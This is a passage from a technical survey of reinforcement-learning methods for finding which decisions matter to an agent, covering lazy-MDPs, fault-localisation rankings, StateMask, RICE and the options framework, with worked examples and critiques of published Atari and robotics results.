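For tasks too large to solve exactly, Jacq and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network agent from 2015 that learns Atari games from screen images. They used a random default and showed frames in which the agent took control:

- In *Breakout*, with η = 0.1, the agent took control only moments before the paddle had to hit the ball.
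- In *Ms Pacman*, with η = 0.5, it deferred during the opening frames, when it could not move, and while it collected nearby bonuses. When ghosts approached, it took control for a frame or a short sequence, for instance to reach a power-up or catch a ghost.
- In *Bowling*, with η = 0.04, it took control while preparing to throw and deferred once the ball was rolling.

*Bowling* is the clearest check because nothing the player does after the throw can affect the ball, so deferring then is certainly right. In *Ms Pacman*, an observer has to guess which ghost or bonus explains a moment of control. Jacq and colleagues call their measure of importance qualitative and conclude that the timing matches their intuitions. Because they selected the frames, the frames show that sensible labels are possible in these games, but not how often the labels are sensible. The three penalties differ by a factor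 of more than twelve, so the frames also don't show whether the labels would look equally sensible at another penalty.

### Score against the share of control

Jacq and colleagues also measured how much the agent could defer without losing points. They used six Atari games in which useful rewards are hard to find: *Bank Heist*, *Frostbite*, *Ms Pacman*, *Zaxxon*, *Gravitar* and *Private Eye*. In each game, they trained agents with a random default policy at penalties of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds. They compared the scores with those of an ordinary DQN and highlighted four of the games.

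| Game | Score relative to ordinary DQN | Share of steps under the agent's control |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Almost 100% | Under 10% |
| Zaxxon | 80% | Under 30% |
| Private Eye | Over 100% | 20% |
| Frostbite | 200% | Not quoted; the penalty was low |

These results support the idea that a few decisions account for most of an agent's performance. In *Gravitar*, more than nine in ten actions were random, yet the score barely fell. But three runs per setting are few for games whose scores vary so much, and the highlighted figures are among the best points on the curves. A percentage of DQN's score also means little if DQN itself scores badly, as it may well in *Gravitar* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are sparse.

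The doubled *Frostbite* score must come from the training process, and Jacq and colleagues attribute it to better exploration. An agent that solves its lazy-MDP exactly already gets the maximum task reward at η = 0, so raising the penalty η cannot increase that reward.

They tested that explanation by adding an apple to *Key-Door-Treasure*. Reaching it earned a reward of 0.1 and ended the run. Q-learning agents with no penalty usually settled for the apple and never learned to fetch the treasure. With a penalty of η = 0.03, the agents learned the best behaviour, but at η = 0.05 they never took control. The results are averages over 100 seeds, more than in any of the other 2022 experiments.

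At η = 0.03, four deliberate steps towards the apple incur a total penalty of 0.12, which exceeds the apple's reward. An agent that has found only the apple therefore does better to defer when it is that far away or further. The random default keeps it wandering until it finds the key and eventually the treasure, whose reward is large enough to justify deliberate steps. At η = 0.05, the learners may have failed to discover that the treasure justifies the penalty, since the exact solution of the version without the apple still included control states near the treasure at the same η.

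### Half-trained agents as defaults

The extended version of the paper reports a larger experiment on 60 Atari games, where the default was a DQN agent that had reached half of its eventual performance. Jacq and colleagues compared three methods: training a lazy agent on top of this default, training a new DQN from scratch, and a *warm restart*, which continues training from the default agent's network weights. They scaled each game's score against human performance and measured the median over the games.

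With η = 0.05, the lazy agent improved faster than the one trained from scratch. The warm restart also improved quickly at first, but it was less stable and eventually got worse. The lazy agent's final median was no higher than that of the agent trained from scratch, though it learned better policies in some games where exploration is hard, including *Frostbite*, *Zaxxon*, *Qbert* and *Wizard of Wor*. When Jacq and colleagues chose the best penalty for each game separately, the lazy agents clearly outperformed those trained from scratch. But choosing a penalty by its results tends to overstate the method's performance unless fresh runs confirm the choice.

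This experiment shows that an agent can build on an older policy without sharing its network, so a program or a controller could fill the same role. The experiment does not test the labels, because Jacq and colleagues plotted how often the agent took control in each game but did not examine whether it took control in the states where the half-trained agent played badly.

### A state can lose its mark and regain it

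As η rises, a control state can disappear and later return, although the *Key-Door-Treasure* results suggest a simpler pattern in which control states disappear one by one, the least important first. The following calculation, which is new and not one of Jacq and colleagues' results, shows how a state can return.

An undiscounted task with a random default begins at a fork. Going left ends the run with a reward of 0.8. Going right leads to the chain of ten binary choices described above, where ten correct choices earn 1 and any error earns nothing. At the penalties in the table below, an agent that enters the chain takes control at every step, so the chain is worth 1 − 10η. At the fork, taking control to go left is worth 0.8 − η, taking control to go right is worth 1 − 11η, and deferring is worth the average of 0.8 and 1 − 10η.

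| η | Going left | Going right | Deferring | Choice at the fork | Average task reward | Average number of paid decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 | Control, right | 1.0 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Deferral | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Control, left | 0.8 | 1 |

At η = 0.01, the larger reward on the right-hand branch outweighs the penalties for reaching it. At 0.02, the later penalties on that branch cancel its advantage, so the two branches are equally good and the agent defers at the fork. At 0.04, those later penalties are large enough that the agent accepts a penalty at the fork to turn left. The agent defers at the fork only when η is between about 0.017 and 0.025, and it continues to override the default to turn left until η reaches about 0.4.

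Someone who trained this agent only at η = 0.02 would conclude that the fork is unimportant, although the two routes have different rewards and require very different amounts of work. The fork gets this label because the penalties and rewards happen to balance at that value of η.

Although a state can return, the average number of penalized decisions cannot increase as η rises. Suppose policy 1 is best at a low η and policy 2 is best at a higher one. If policy 2 took control more often, its total penalty would grow faster with η than policy 1's. Since policy 1 was at least as good at the low η, it would be strictly better at the high one, which contradicts policy 2 being best there. In the fork, the number falls from 11 to 5 to 1. In tasks with discounting, the rule applies to the discounted number. *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2021) contains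 the corresponding result for a related family of problems, where the total time spent passive never falls as passivity becomes more profitable.

### How often such reversals happen

That family, *restless bandits*, comes from research on scheduling and resource allocation. A manager oversees many processes, such as machines that need maintenance, but can attend to only a few at a time, and the others keep changing. Whittle's method imposes a penalty for attending to a process and ranks each state by the penalty at which attending to it stops being worthwhile. The ranking works only if no state becomes worth attending to again at a higher penalty, a property called *indexability*. *Asymptotically optimal pilot allocation over Markovian fading channels* (2016) remarks that not every problem has this property, although it seems natural.

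A single process of this kind, with the two actions "attend" and "rest", is a lazy-MDP whose default always rests, so the findings about indexability apply to the labels. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (Gast, Gaujal and Khun, 2022) gives a three-state example in which the best policy acts only in state 1 at a penalty of 0.6 and only in state 3 at 0.7.

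They also generated 100,000 random problems of each size and type and counted those without reversals. When every state could lead to every other, none of the 50-state problems had reversals. When each state could lead only to itself and its immediate neighbours, 98,731 of the three-state problems had no reversals, compared with only 54,129 of the ten-state problems and 1,823 of the 50-state problems. Gridworlds and video games are closer to the second type, since one action usually changes the situation only a little. Their rate of reversals could still be much lower than these counts suggest, because their rewards are not random and because the test also counts reversals at negative penalties, which a lazy-MDP does not use.

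*Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) proves that a small enough discount factor rules out reversals in a system that chooses when to request updates from remote sources. The same argument applies to lazy-MDPs. If the penalty rises by x, deferring avoids an extra x now, while the extra penalties from the next step onwards can total at most γx/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.5 or less, the second amount cannot exceed the first, so raising the penalty never makes deferring worse relative to any other action. But Jacq and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in the apple experiment, where the extra future penalties could total up to 99 times the amount avoided now, so this argument does not rule out reversals there.

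### Sweeping the penalty

One remedy is to solve the task at many penalties and record every state's label at each one. *Indexability of Finite State Restless Multi-Armed Bandit and Rollout Policy* (Mittal, Meshram and colleagues, 2023) does this for restless bandits. It runs value iteration at each penalty on a grid and records the chosen actions in a table with one row per state and one column per penalty. A state has a clear threshold if its row changes only once, from active to passive. If the row then changes back to active, the label has reversed.

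On the strip, such a table would show that A stops being a control state at an η of about 0.13, B at 0.25 and C at 1.29. The bridge is the only control state over most of the range, so that result does not depend on a particular choice of η. For the fork, the table would show a short interval of deferral between two intervals of control. The table should also record which action the agent takes, because the fork has the same label at η = 0.01 and η = 0.04 even though the agent goes in opposite directions at those two values.

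A grid can miss a reversal that falls between two of its penalties. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) plots the best policy at penalties of 0.4 and 0.5 and finds that the passive region grows, as it should in an indexable problem. These two values alone could not rule out a reversal between them. Gast and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the exact penalties at which the best policy changes. While the policy stays the same, each state's advantage from acting changes linearly with the penalty, so their algorithm can find where the next advantage crosses zero. It handles 1,000 states in under a second and 15,000 in less than ten minutes, but it needs the full table of transition probabilities and allows only two actions.

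Limiting how often the agent may act, as in *Timing is Everything*, is not a substitute for a sweep. In the fork example, a limit of five penalized decisions on average would select η = 0.02 and hide the fork.

For agents that learn from screen images, a sweep requires training a new network at every penalty. The Atari experiments used six penalties and three seeds, which required 18 training runs per game. The trained agents visit different states, so to compare their labels, each agent must choose whether to act or defer on the same recorded frames. A label that changes between two penalties may still reflect variation between training runs. Only comparing several seeds at the same penalty can show how large that variation usually is.

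## Finding, after training, the decisions an agent did not need to make

The labels from a lazy-MDP describe an agent that learned to defer. To label an ordinary agent after training, Pouget and colleagues make it take a default action in random sets of states and use statistics to work out which replacements hurt its performance. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to choose which actions to replace. Both methods work without access to the agent's internals, but they need many runs in which some of its actions are replaced, so in practice they need a simulator.

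### Runs with random states switched to the default

Pouget and colleagues borrowed a technique from software testing called *spectrum-based fault localisation*. A tester runs a program many times, records which lines ran each time and whether the output was right, and suspects the lines that ran often in failed runs and rarely in successful ones. For an agent, states replace lines, and taking the default action in a state is the suspected fault.

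Each test run begins with the agent in full control. When the agent first reaches a state in that run, the procedure switches the state to the default with probability μ. The choice holds for the rest of the run, even if the agent returns to that state. The run passes or fails according to a condition the user has picked, such as reaching the goal or scoring more than X points. The next run draws a new set of states. In the experiments, μ was 0.2 in gridworlds and Atari games and 0.4 in *CartPole*, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. There were 5,000 runs for each gridworld and for *CartPole*, and at most 1,000 for each Atari game.

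The statistics need both passes and failures. Nearly every run fails if μ is too high and passes if it is too low, so the user has to adjust μ and X until passes and failures are roughly balanced. A state that the agent reaches only after scoring X points cannot change whether the run passes, so it gets a low score even if it matters a lot for reaching a higher total.

Most exact Atari screens would appear in only one run, so the procedure shrinks each screen to 18 × 14 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness and treats screens that then look identical as one state.

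### Scoring a state as if it were a line of code

For each state, the procedure looks at the runs that visited it and counts four things: failures and passes where the default acted there (F_d and P_d), and failures and passes where the agent acted there (F_a and P_a). It then applies four standard formulas:

- Ochiai: F_d / √((F_d + F_a) × (F_d + P_d))
- Tarantula: f / (f + p), where f = F_d / (F_d + F_a) and p = P_d / (P_d + P_a)
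- Zoltar: F_d / (F_d + F_a + P_d + 10,000 × F_a × P_d / F_d)
- Wong-II: F_d − P_d

Suppose 100 runs all visit a bridge and a corridor, and the default acts in each of them 20 times. These invented counts give the following scores.

| | Bridge | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| F_d (default acted, run failed) | 16 | 9 |
| P_d (default acted, run passed) | 4 | 11 |
| F_a (agent acted, run failed) | 24 | 31 |
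| P_a (agent acted, run passed) | 56 | 49 |
| Ochiai | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Tarantula | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Zoltar | 0.00027 | 0.000024 |
| Wong-II | 12 | −2 |

The Ochiai score for the bridge is 16 / √(40 × 20), or 0.57. The score is high when the default acted there in many of the failed runs and most runs with the default there failed. All four formulas rank the bridge first.

The definitions printed in the paper would reverse this order, because the paper ranks high scores first and the Ochiai score would be 0.42 for the bridge and 0.55 for the corridor. The definitions treat the agent's own action, rather than the default, as the equivalent of "this line ran". The error is probably in the text rather than the experiments, because the published examples look right. In *CartPole*, the highest scores go to states where the pole is close to falling, although it is upright most of the time. In a gridworld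 where the default repeats the previous action, turning points score higher than straight stretches.

In the example, 24 runs failed because of defaults in other states, even though the agent was in control on the bridge. Those defaults add noise to the scores. Each score measures the harm from deferring in one state while the agent also defers in about a fifth of the others. It therefore doesn't assume perfect play afterwards, and it doesn't describe an agent that has learned to work around the default.

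### Pruned policies: few states can mean many steps

Pouget and colleagues check a ranking by building *pruned policies*, which keep the agent's choice in the top-ranked states and use the default in all the others, with no retraining. They look for the smallest set of states that recovers 90 per cent of the original reward. For Atari, they measure reward as the improvement over random play. They report both the share of distinct states in which the agent keeps control and the share of steps at which it acts, and these can be very different.

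| Task | States kept | Steps under the agent's control | Steps needed with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| Krull | 75% | 35% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| MiniGrid (gridworld) | 49% | 76% | 98% |
| BattleZone | 30% | 84% | 84% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 97% | 92% |
| DemonAttack | 20% | 98% | 99% |

In *DemonAttack*, the pruned policy defers to the default in four-fifths of the states but at only 2 per cent of the steps, because it rarely visits those states. The pruned agent therefore behaves almost the same as the original. In *Pong*, the default could replace more than half of the agent's actions.

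The share of steps is a better test of whether a few decisions account for most of the performance, and by that measure the evidence is mixed. Of the 23 Atari games, 17 reached the 90 per cent mark, but in 13 of those the agent still chose its own move on more than 80 per cent of steps. Only *Krull*, *Pong*, *Breakout* and *James Bond* needed it to do so on fewer than 60 per cent. The published curves are also somewhat generous, because at each point they use whichever of the four formulas did best and carry forward the best result from any smaller set of states.

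A low share of steps may still be possible in the other games, because the ranking is not designed to minimise steps and the agent never learned to work with the default. A lazy agent can choose a route on which deferring is safe, while a pruned agent has to follow its old route with some of its decisions replaced by the default.

Six games never recovered 90 per cent of the original reward: *Alien*, *Bank Heist*, *Boxing*, *Chopper Command*, *Road Runner* and *Yars' Revenge*. *Alien* and *Boxing* did not recover even half. A pruned policy also uses the default in any state that the test runs never visited, so these results do not show that every decision matters in these games. In *Boxing*, unvisited states made up 75 per cent of those the agent met, so it still mostly deferred after regaining control of every ranked state, and it recovered only 30 per cent of its score. Pouget and colleagues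 point out that letting the agent act in unranked states would avoid this. More test runs or a better way of grouping screens would also avoid it. When they described *Breakout* by the positions of the ball and paddle instead of a shrunken image, the share of steps fell from 54 to 41 per cent, although the share of states rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

They also compared a good *CartPole* agent with a poor one whose training they had stopped early. The two chose the same action in about 64 per cent of states overall but in 80 per cent of the top-ranked tenth. This is only one comparison in a simple task, but it suggests that agents learn the most important decisions first. If that holds more widely, a lazy agent with a half-trained default would tend to defer to it in the most important states, leaving them unmarked.

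### The effect of another default

Pouget and colleagues repeated most of the experiments with a random default action, drawn once for each state in a run and then kept. The results for most games changed by 10 percentage points or less, so they concluded that the choice of default does not affect their findings. For some tasks, however, the change is large.

| Task | Steps under control, default repeats the last action | Steps under control, random default |
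|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 61% |
| Pong | 42% | 96% |
| Breakout | 54% | 95% |
| Phoenix | 97% | 71% |
| Berzerk | 88% | 90% of reward never recovered |
| Qbert | 84% | 90% of reward never recovered |
| Riverraid | 99% | 90% of reward never recovered |

*Pong* is one of the best examples of a game where repeating the last action can replace the agent's decisions, but when the default is a random action, the agent has to make nearly all of them itself. This is probably because repeating the last action continues a movement the agent started, while a random action pushes the paddle away from where the agent wanted it. The finding that 58 per cent of the agent's *Pong* moves were unnecessary therefore depends on using repetition as the default.

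### One decision at a time, or several together

Fault localisation looks for correlations across runs in which many states change at once. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) measures the effect of one change directly. It compares the expected return when the agent takes its own action at step t with the average return when it takes a random action then. The agent plays normally at every other step. On the strip with the bridge, this effect, discounted back to the start, is about 0.06 at A, 0.08 at B and 0.85 at C.

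This definition is easier to interpret than a suspiciousness score, but in twenty gridworlds with lava, pruned policies built from it performed only about as well overall as those built from fault localisation. The definition also misses decisions that can substitute for each other. Suppose a paddle can reach the ball by moving at either of two moments. Randomising either one alone does no harm, so both get an effect of zero, but randomising both makes the paddle miss the ball. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to later work.

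Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, rank groups of states by how much the agent's decisions in them matter. In one set of runs, they use the default in most states and, when the agent succeeds, record the states where it still chose its own action. In another set, they use the default in only a few states and record those states when the agent fails. They then use principal component analysis, a technique for finding quantities that vary together, to group states that tend to matter in the same runs. Finally, they test each group by letting the agent act only in that group, with the default everywhere else, and measuring its reward.

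In *Bowling* and *Krull*, these groups recovered most of the reward with clearly fewer states than fault localisation needed. In *Krull*, one version also needed the smallest share of steps of any method Levin and Chockler tried, which fits their idea that some states matter only in combination. But they selected these two games because the games suited the method, and they report mixed results in many others. They recommend trying several rankings on each task.

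Testers can also use rankings to decide where to look for faults. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024), a paper on importance-driven testing of reinforcement-learning agents, cites the ranking by Pouget and colleagues.

### A second network that learns what to randomise

A table of counts is no help with a state that is missing from it, so *StateMask* uses a neural network, which can generalise to new states. This *mask network* takes the current state as input and outputs the probability of replacing the agent's action. When the mask is on, the environment receives a random action other than the one the agent chose; otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead. The agent never changes, so it can be treated as part of the mask network's environment, and training the mask is a reinforcement-learning problem with two actions, "keep" and "randomise".

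Cheng and colleagues train the mask to

minimise |J(masked agent) − J(agent)|, with an average masking rate of at least c

where J is the expected discounted return. The condition on the masking rate is necessary because a mask that never switched on would match the agent's return perfectly.

The absolute value makes training awkward. An obvious approach is to push the masked return up when it is too low and down when it is too high, but this can overshoot in both directions forever. Cheng and colleagues limit each update instead. Suppose the agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 7. Any new return from 7 to 13 is at least as close to 10 as before, so the update tries to raise the return without exceeding 13. The training loop works as follows:

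1. Estimate the agent's own return from 500 runs. This happens once.
2. Run the masked agent and record each choice to keep or randomise, and the rewards that followed.
3. Estimate how much better or worse each choice turned out than the average in that state.
4. Make the better choices slightly more probable, with an added bonus of weight w for masking.
5. Adjust a multiplier, λ, which rises when the predicted return exceeds the ceiling and falls when it is below. If λ is above 1, step 4 pushes the return down instead of up.
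6. Return to step 2.

They prove that exact updates of this kind never widen the gap between the two returns. Their program uses approximations, so the proof does not strictly cover it, but they report that the gap narrowed steadily in all ten tasks they tried.

The required masking rate c appears in the program only through the bonus weight w, which is set to zero in five of the ten tasks, including *CartPole* and *StarCraft II*. In those tasks, training does not favour masking a harmless state over keeping it. The network's probabilities can still rank the states, but the mask may stay off in states where the agent's choice was not needed.

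### Machine tests of the mask

The ten tasks range from *CartPole* and *Pong* to *Connect 4*, the card game DouDizhu, simulated robot contests and *StarCraft II*. Masking changed the agent's return by 5.17 per cent on average. The change was zero in *CartPole*, 0.89 per cent in *Pong*, 11.02 per cent in the board game Breakthrough and 14.98 per cent in DouDizhu. The masks did little harm, but so would masks that rarely switched on, so these figures are more informative alongside the share of steps masked. Cheng and colleagues plot that share for *Pong* and for *You-Shall-Not-Pass*, in which one robot tries to run past another.

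Their main test concerns *fidelity*, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the agent's results. It has four steps:

1. Record a run and rank its steps by importance.
2. Take the top 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent and find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
3. Replay the run up to that stretch, take random actions for its whole length, and let the agent finish.
4. Calculate log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of stretch / length of run).

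If randomising a tenth of the run produces half of the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.1), or about 1.6. A high score means that a short stretch had a large effect.

*StateMask* scored higher than three rivals in all ten tasks, over 500 runs per task. EDGE fits a statistical model to recorded runs, and Value-max ranks states by their estimated value. LazyMDP, despite its name, does not use a lazy agent. It calculates the lazy-gap from the ordinary trained agent's Q-values, which Cheng and colleagues approximated where the agent had none. The comparison therefore shows that the mask network beats a lazy-gap calculated after training, but not how it compares with the labels of an agent trained in a lazy-MDP, which can differ.

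The fidelity test also suits the mask network, since both define importance by how random actions affect the reward. In a second test, a little further from the training objective, Cheng and colleagues attacked the agent during the 10 per cent of steps that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in its winning rate in percentage points.

| Game | StateMask | Lazy-gap | EDGE | Value-max |
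|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 14.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.4 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 18.6 |

The lead is large in *Pong* and negligible in *Kick-And-Defend*, a robot penalty shoot-out. It usually shrinks when the attacker is allowed to interfere more often. When interference is allowed at 30 per cent of steps, *StateMask*, the lazy-gap and Value-max all cut the winning rate in *You-Shall-Not-Pass* by about 62 points.

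Some individual masks are informative. In a *StarCraft II* game that the agent won with an early attack, the network marked the opening steps, when the agent chose what to build, as important and gave low importance to the final destruction of the enemy base. The enemy army was already gone, and the agent's units attack automatically, so the agent could no longer affect the result.

### Why match the agent's return instead of maximising it?

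A mask that maximised return would be simpler to train, but it would treat an agent's mistakes differently. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated decisions. In the first, its action earns 0 and the alternatives earn 1. In the second, these rewards are reversed. The mask would randomise the first decision and keep the second, so it would label the first "unimportant" even though that decision lost the agent half the available reward.

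Cheng and colleagues tested this on four weak agents, most taken from halfway through training. The mask that maximised return had lower fidelity than *StateMask* and changed the agents' returns more. In Breakthrough, for example, the change was 28.57 per cent, against 12.89 per cent for *StateMask*. The return-maximising mask improved the agents by randomising their actions at steps where they went wrong.

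The same example also shows a weakness in matching. Randomising both decisions leaves the total at 1, so a mask trained to match the return while masking as much as possible would randomise both, labelling two decisive moments as unimportant because their effects cancel. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Neither problem arises if, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own, given that the agent plays normally afterwards. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption. Its proof writes the change in return from masking as a sum, over all the states visited, of the chance of masking times the average gain from a random action. Each term is zero or negative, so masking cannot raise the return. Maximizing the masked return therefore brings it as close as possible to the agent's.

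This removes the ceiling and the multiplier from the training loop. The mask network can learn with a standard algorithm from the reward

R′ = R + α × (1 if the mask is on, 0 if it is off)

where α is a small bonus that stops the network from leaving the mask off all the time.

The assumption is weaker than it may look, since an agent can be far from optimal and still beat random action in every state. But the assumption must have been false for at least some of the weak agents in the 2023 experiment, because masking improved them. *RICE* is a method for improving agents whose training has stalled, which are the most likely to have states where the assumption is false.

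### What the simpler mask achieved

In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues compared the two ways of training a mask in eight applications: four simulated robots, cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving, and altering malware to test a detector. The two methods had similar fidelity scores, and both beat a random choice of steps. On average, the simpler mask took 16.8 per cent less time to train. Changing α from 0.0001 to 0.01 had little effect on fidelity.

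Despite that stability, the labels may depend on α, because the fidelity test uses only the order of the steps, and changing α can move the boundary between "keep" and "randomise" without changing that order. The bonuses were also tiny compared with the reward. The simulated robot HalfCheetah earned a reward of about 2,000 over 1,000 steps before refinement, while masking every step would have earned a total bonus of between 0.1 and 10. With bonuses this small, a perfectly trained mask would randomise only steps where the agent's choice made almost no difference to its reward.

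The marked states proved useful for further training. *RICE* starts some new training runs from the most important state in a recorded run and the rest from the usual starting point, and it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The driving agent's score rose from 10.30 to 17.03. It rose only to 11.72 when the starting states were chosen at random from the same runs, so the mask had found states worth practising. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the advantage was small. Its score rose from 3,559 to 3,664 with the marked states and to 3,649 with random ones. In *Mountain Car*, the original agent had never got far from its starting point, so there were no important states to mark, and the method did no better than the exploration reward alone.

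The mask also helped Cheng and colleagues find a programming error. The malware agent often repeated one alteration several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask marked only the first as important. They traced this mismatch to the reward, which compared each new version of the file with the original instead of the previous version. After they corrected this and enlarged the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent evaded the detector in 72.0 per cent of runs, up from 42.2 per cent.

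### Masks for several agents

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends masking to tasks with several agents. Each agent has its own mask network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if the number is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. The agents share lists of the states in which they acted at random, so that they can explore other states in the next round.

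Unlike the methods above, *MAGIC-MASK* trains the policies and the masks together, so it does not explain an agent that already exists. Part of its training objective pushes the mask's average output towards 0.5. An output of exactly 0.5 everywhere would satisfy that part perfectly but make the agent act at random in every state, so a separate reward-preserving term has to prevent this.

Maliha and Hougen report higher final rewards than *StateMask* in all four of their main tasks, for example 14 against 11 in DouDizhu. This is evidence about training, since an agent can perform better without being better explained. Their "fidelity between agents", 0.91 or 0.92 against 0.78 for *StateMask*, measures how similarly the agents behave under shared masks, not whether the masks match what drives the results. In the most relevant test, randomising the marked steps reduced reward by 15.0 to 16.2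 per cent, compared with 11.6 to 12.4 per cent for *StateMask*. Maliha and Hougen first explain that a larger fall means better marks, which is right for this test, but they later describe their own result as the smallest fall and count that as a strength. If a larger fall is better, their marks are moderately better than those of *StateMask*.

### When a bonus for masking is a penalty for control

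The reward in *RICE* is closely related to the lazy-MDP. Imagine a lazy agent with a random default whose only way to take control is to do what a particular trained agent would do. Let k be 1 at a step where it follows the trained agent and 0 where it defers. The mask is on exactly when k is 0, so the *RICE* reward at that step is

r + α(1 − k) = (r − αk) + α

The part in brackets is the reward in a lazy-MDP with a control penalty η equal to α. The remaining α arrives at every step whether the mask is on or off. Over a run of T steps, these constants add up to

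α × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = α × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

If every run has the same length, the choice of mask cannot change this sum, so the same mask is optimal under a bonus of α and under a control penalty of α. This is true of HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps.

By the same reasoning as for the lazy-gap, the mask should stay off when

Q(s, agent's action) − average Q(s, a) > α

where Q is the value of an action when the mask continues to operate afterwards, not counting the bonus for the present step.

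In an appendix to *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues state that the mask network approximates a difference of this form, computed from the original agent's Q-values. The derivation shows that the exact quantity uses the masked agent's values, which include the effects of later random actions and bonuses. The two should be close when α is very small.

This rule uses the trained agent's action in place of the best action, which can change the labels. At the earlier fork, which offers 0.8 on the left or 1 after ten correct choices on the right, an ordinary trained agent goes right, while a lazy agent with a penalty of 0.04 takes control to go left. A mask can only follow the trained agent to the right, worth 0.56, or leave the fork to chance, worth 0.70, so it randomises a state where the lazy agent would take control.

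### Runs of different lengths, and which random actions count

When the length of a run depends on what the agent does, the constants no longer cancel. A bonus rewards the mask for making the run longer, since every extra step is another chance to collect α, while a control penalty favors finishing early. The table shows the size of this effect on the strip with the bridge. It gives the level of α or η above which a mask should leave each square to a random move, calculated here for a trained agent that always goes right.

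| Square | Control penalty η | Masking bonus α |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| C (bridge) | 1.29 | 0.57 |

The squares stay in the same order, but with the bonus the mask randomises at less than half the level in every case. A bonus of 0.6 would make the mask randomise even on the bridge, where a penalty of 0.6 would leave the robot in control, partly because a step back into the corridor lets the mask collect more bonuses. The bonus and penalty are not interchangeable in Hopper either, because its runs end when the robot falls, but the values of α in *RICE* are small enough to limit the difference.

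Subtracting α from every step's reward, whether the mask is on or off, would restore the equivalence, because it turns the bonus back into a control penalty for runs of any length.

*StateMask* also differs from a uniform random default in that its random action is never the agent's own. This is still a fixed default as long as the trained policy does not change, but it is a harsher one. With n possible actions, a uniform random choice matches the agent's one time in n. If the agent always picks the same action in a given state, excluding that action multiplies the expected loss from one replacement by n/(n − 1), provided later values stay the same. The factor is 1.2 for the six actions in *Pong*, less than 1.01 for the 165 in *StarCraft II*, and 2 for the two in *CartPole*. In *CartPole*, turning on the mask always reverses the agent's push on the cart, so the label shows whether the agent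 could do the opposite of what it chose without much loss.

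## Deferral, options and hierarchical control

A lazy agent hands control to the default for one step and then decides again. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an older line of work, an agent can hand over control for longer. A top-level policy picks a skill, and the skill chooses the actions until it stops. The standard model of such a skill is the *option*, and the lazy action is a very simple option.

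### The lazy action as a one-step option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- a start set, I, containing the states where the agent may choose the option
- a sub-policy, π, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule, β, which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching each state.

An option for opening a door might start wherever a door is present, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop once the door is open. After each action, the option stops with probability β(s′), where s′ is the new state, and otherwise picks another action. When it stops, the agent chooses again.

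An ordinary action is also an option under this definition. It always makes the same move and has β = 1 in every state, so it lasts one step. In a lazy-MDP, all the agent's options therefore last one step.

| Choice | Start set | Sub-policy | β | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the agent's own actions, a | All states | Always a | 1 everywhere | η |
| The lazy action | All states | The default policy | 1 everywhere | 0 |

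The fee is the only addition to the options framework. Without it, the lazy action could never be better than the best of the agent's own actions, because its value is an average of theirs. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the lazy action, and the labels would be meaningless.

Jacq and colleagues note that learning options from scratch is hard and usually less efficient than standard reinforcement learning. A lazy-MDP avoids much of this difficulty because the default's sub-policy and stopping rule are fixed in advance.

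### A default that runs for several steps

If deferring hands over control for k steps instead of one, the stopping rule must count steps, which a rule based only on the current state cannot do. Sutton and colleagues allow such time-outs with *semi-Markov* options, whose policies and stopping rules may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

The strip with the bridge shows how this affects the labels. The robot is at B, next to the bridge. The default moves at random, and the robot plays its best moves once the deferral ends. These values exclude fees.

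| What the robot does at B | Value |
|---|---|
| Takes control | 0.90 |
| Defers for one step | 0.81 |
| Defers for one step, then defers again unless it is on the bridge | 0.76 |
| Defers for two steps with no way to take control back | 0.52 |

In the last row, the robot makes its second random move on the bridge one time in four, so B could become a control state purely because of the danger at C. If the robot arrives at C in the middle of a deferral, C gets no label, because the robot makes no choice there. On another run the robot might be free to choose when it reaches C, so a label now applies to a moment of choice rather than to a state.

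Sutton and colleagues also describe how to remedy this by interrupting an option whenever choosing again would be worth more than continuing. They show that an agent can do better this way than by following its original plan. An agent that checks after every step goes back to deferring one step at a time, as in the third row of the table.

### Option-critic and the collapse of learned options

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a way to learn the sub-policies, the stopping rules and the top-level policy together from the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options.

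The stopping rule learns from a single comparison. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) the value of choosing an option afresh there. The *advantage* of continuing is

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

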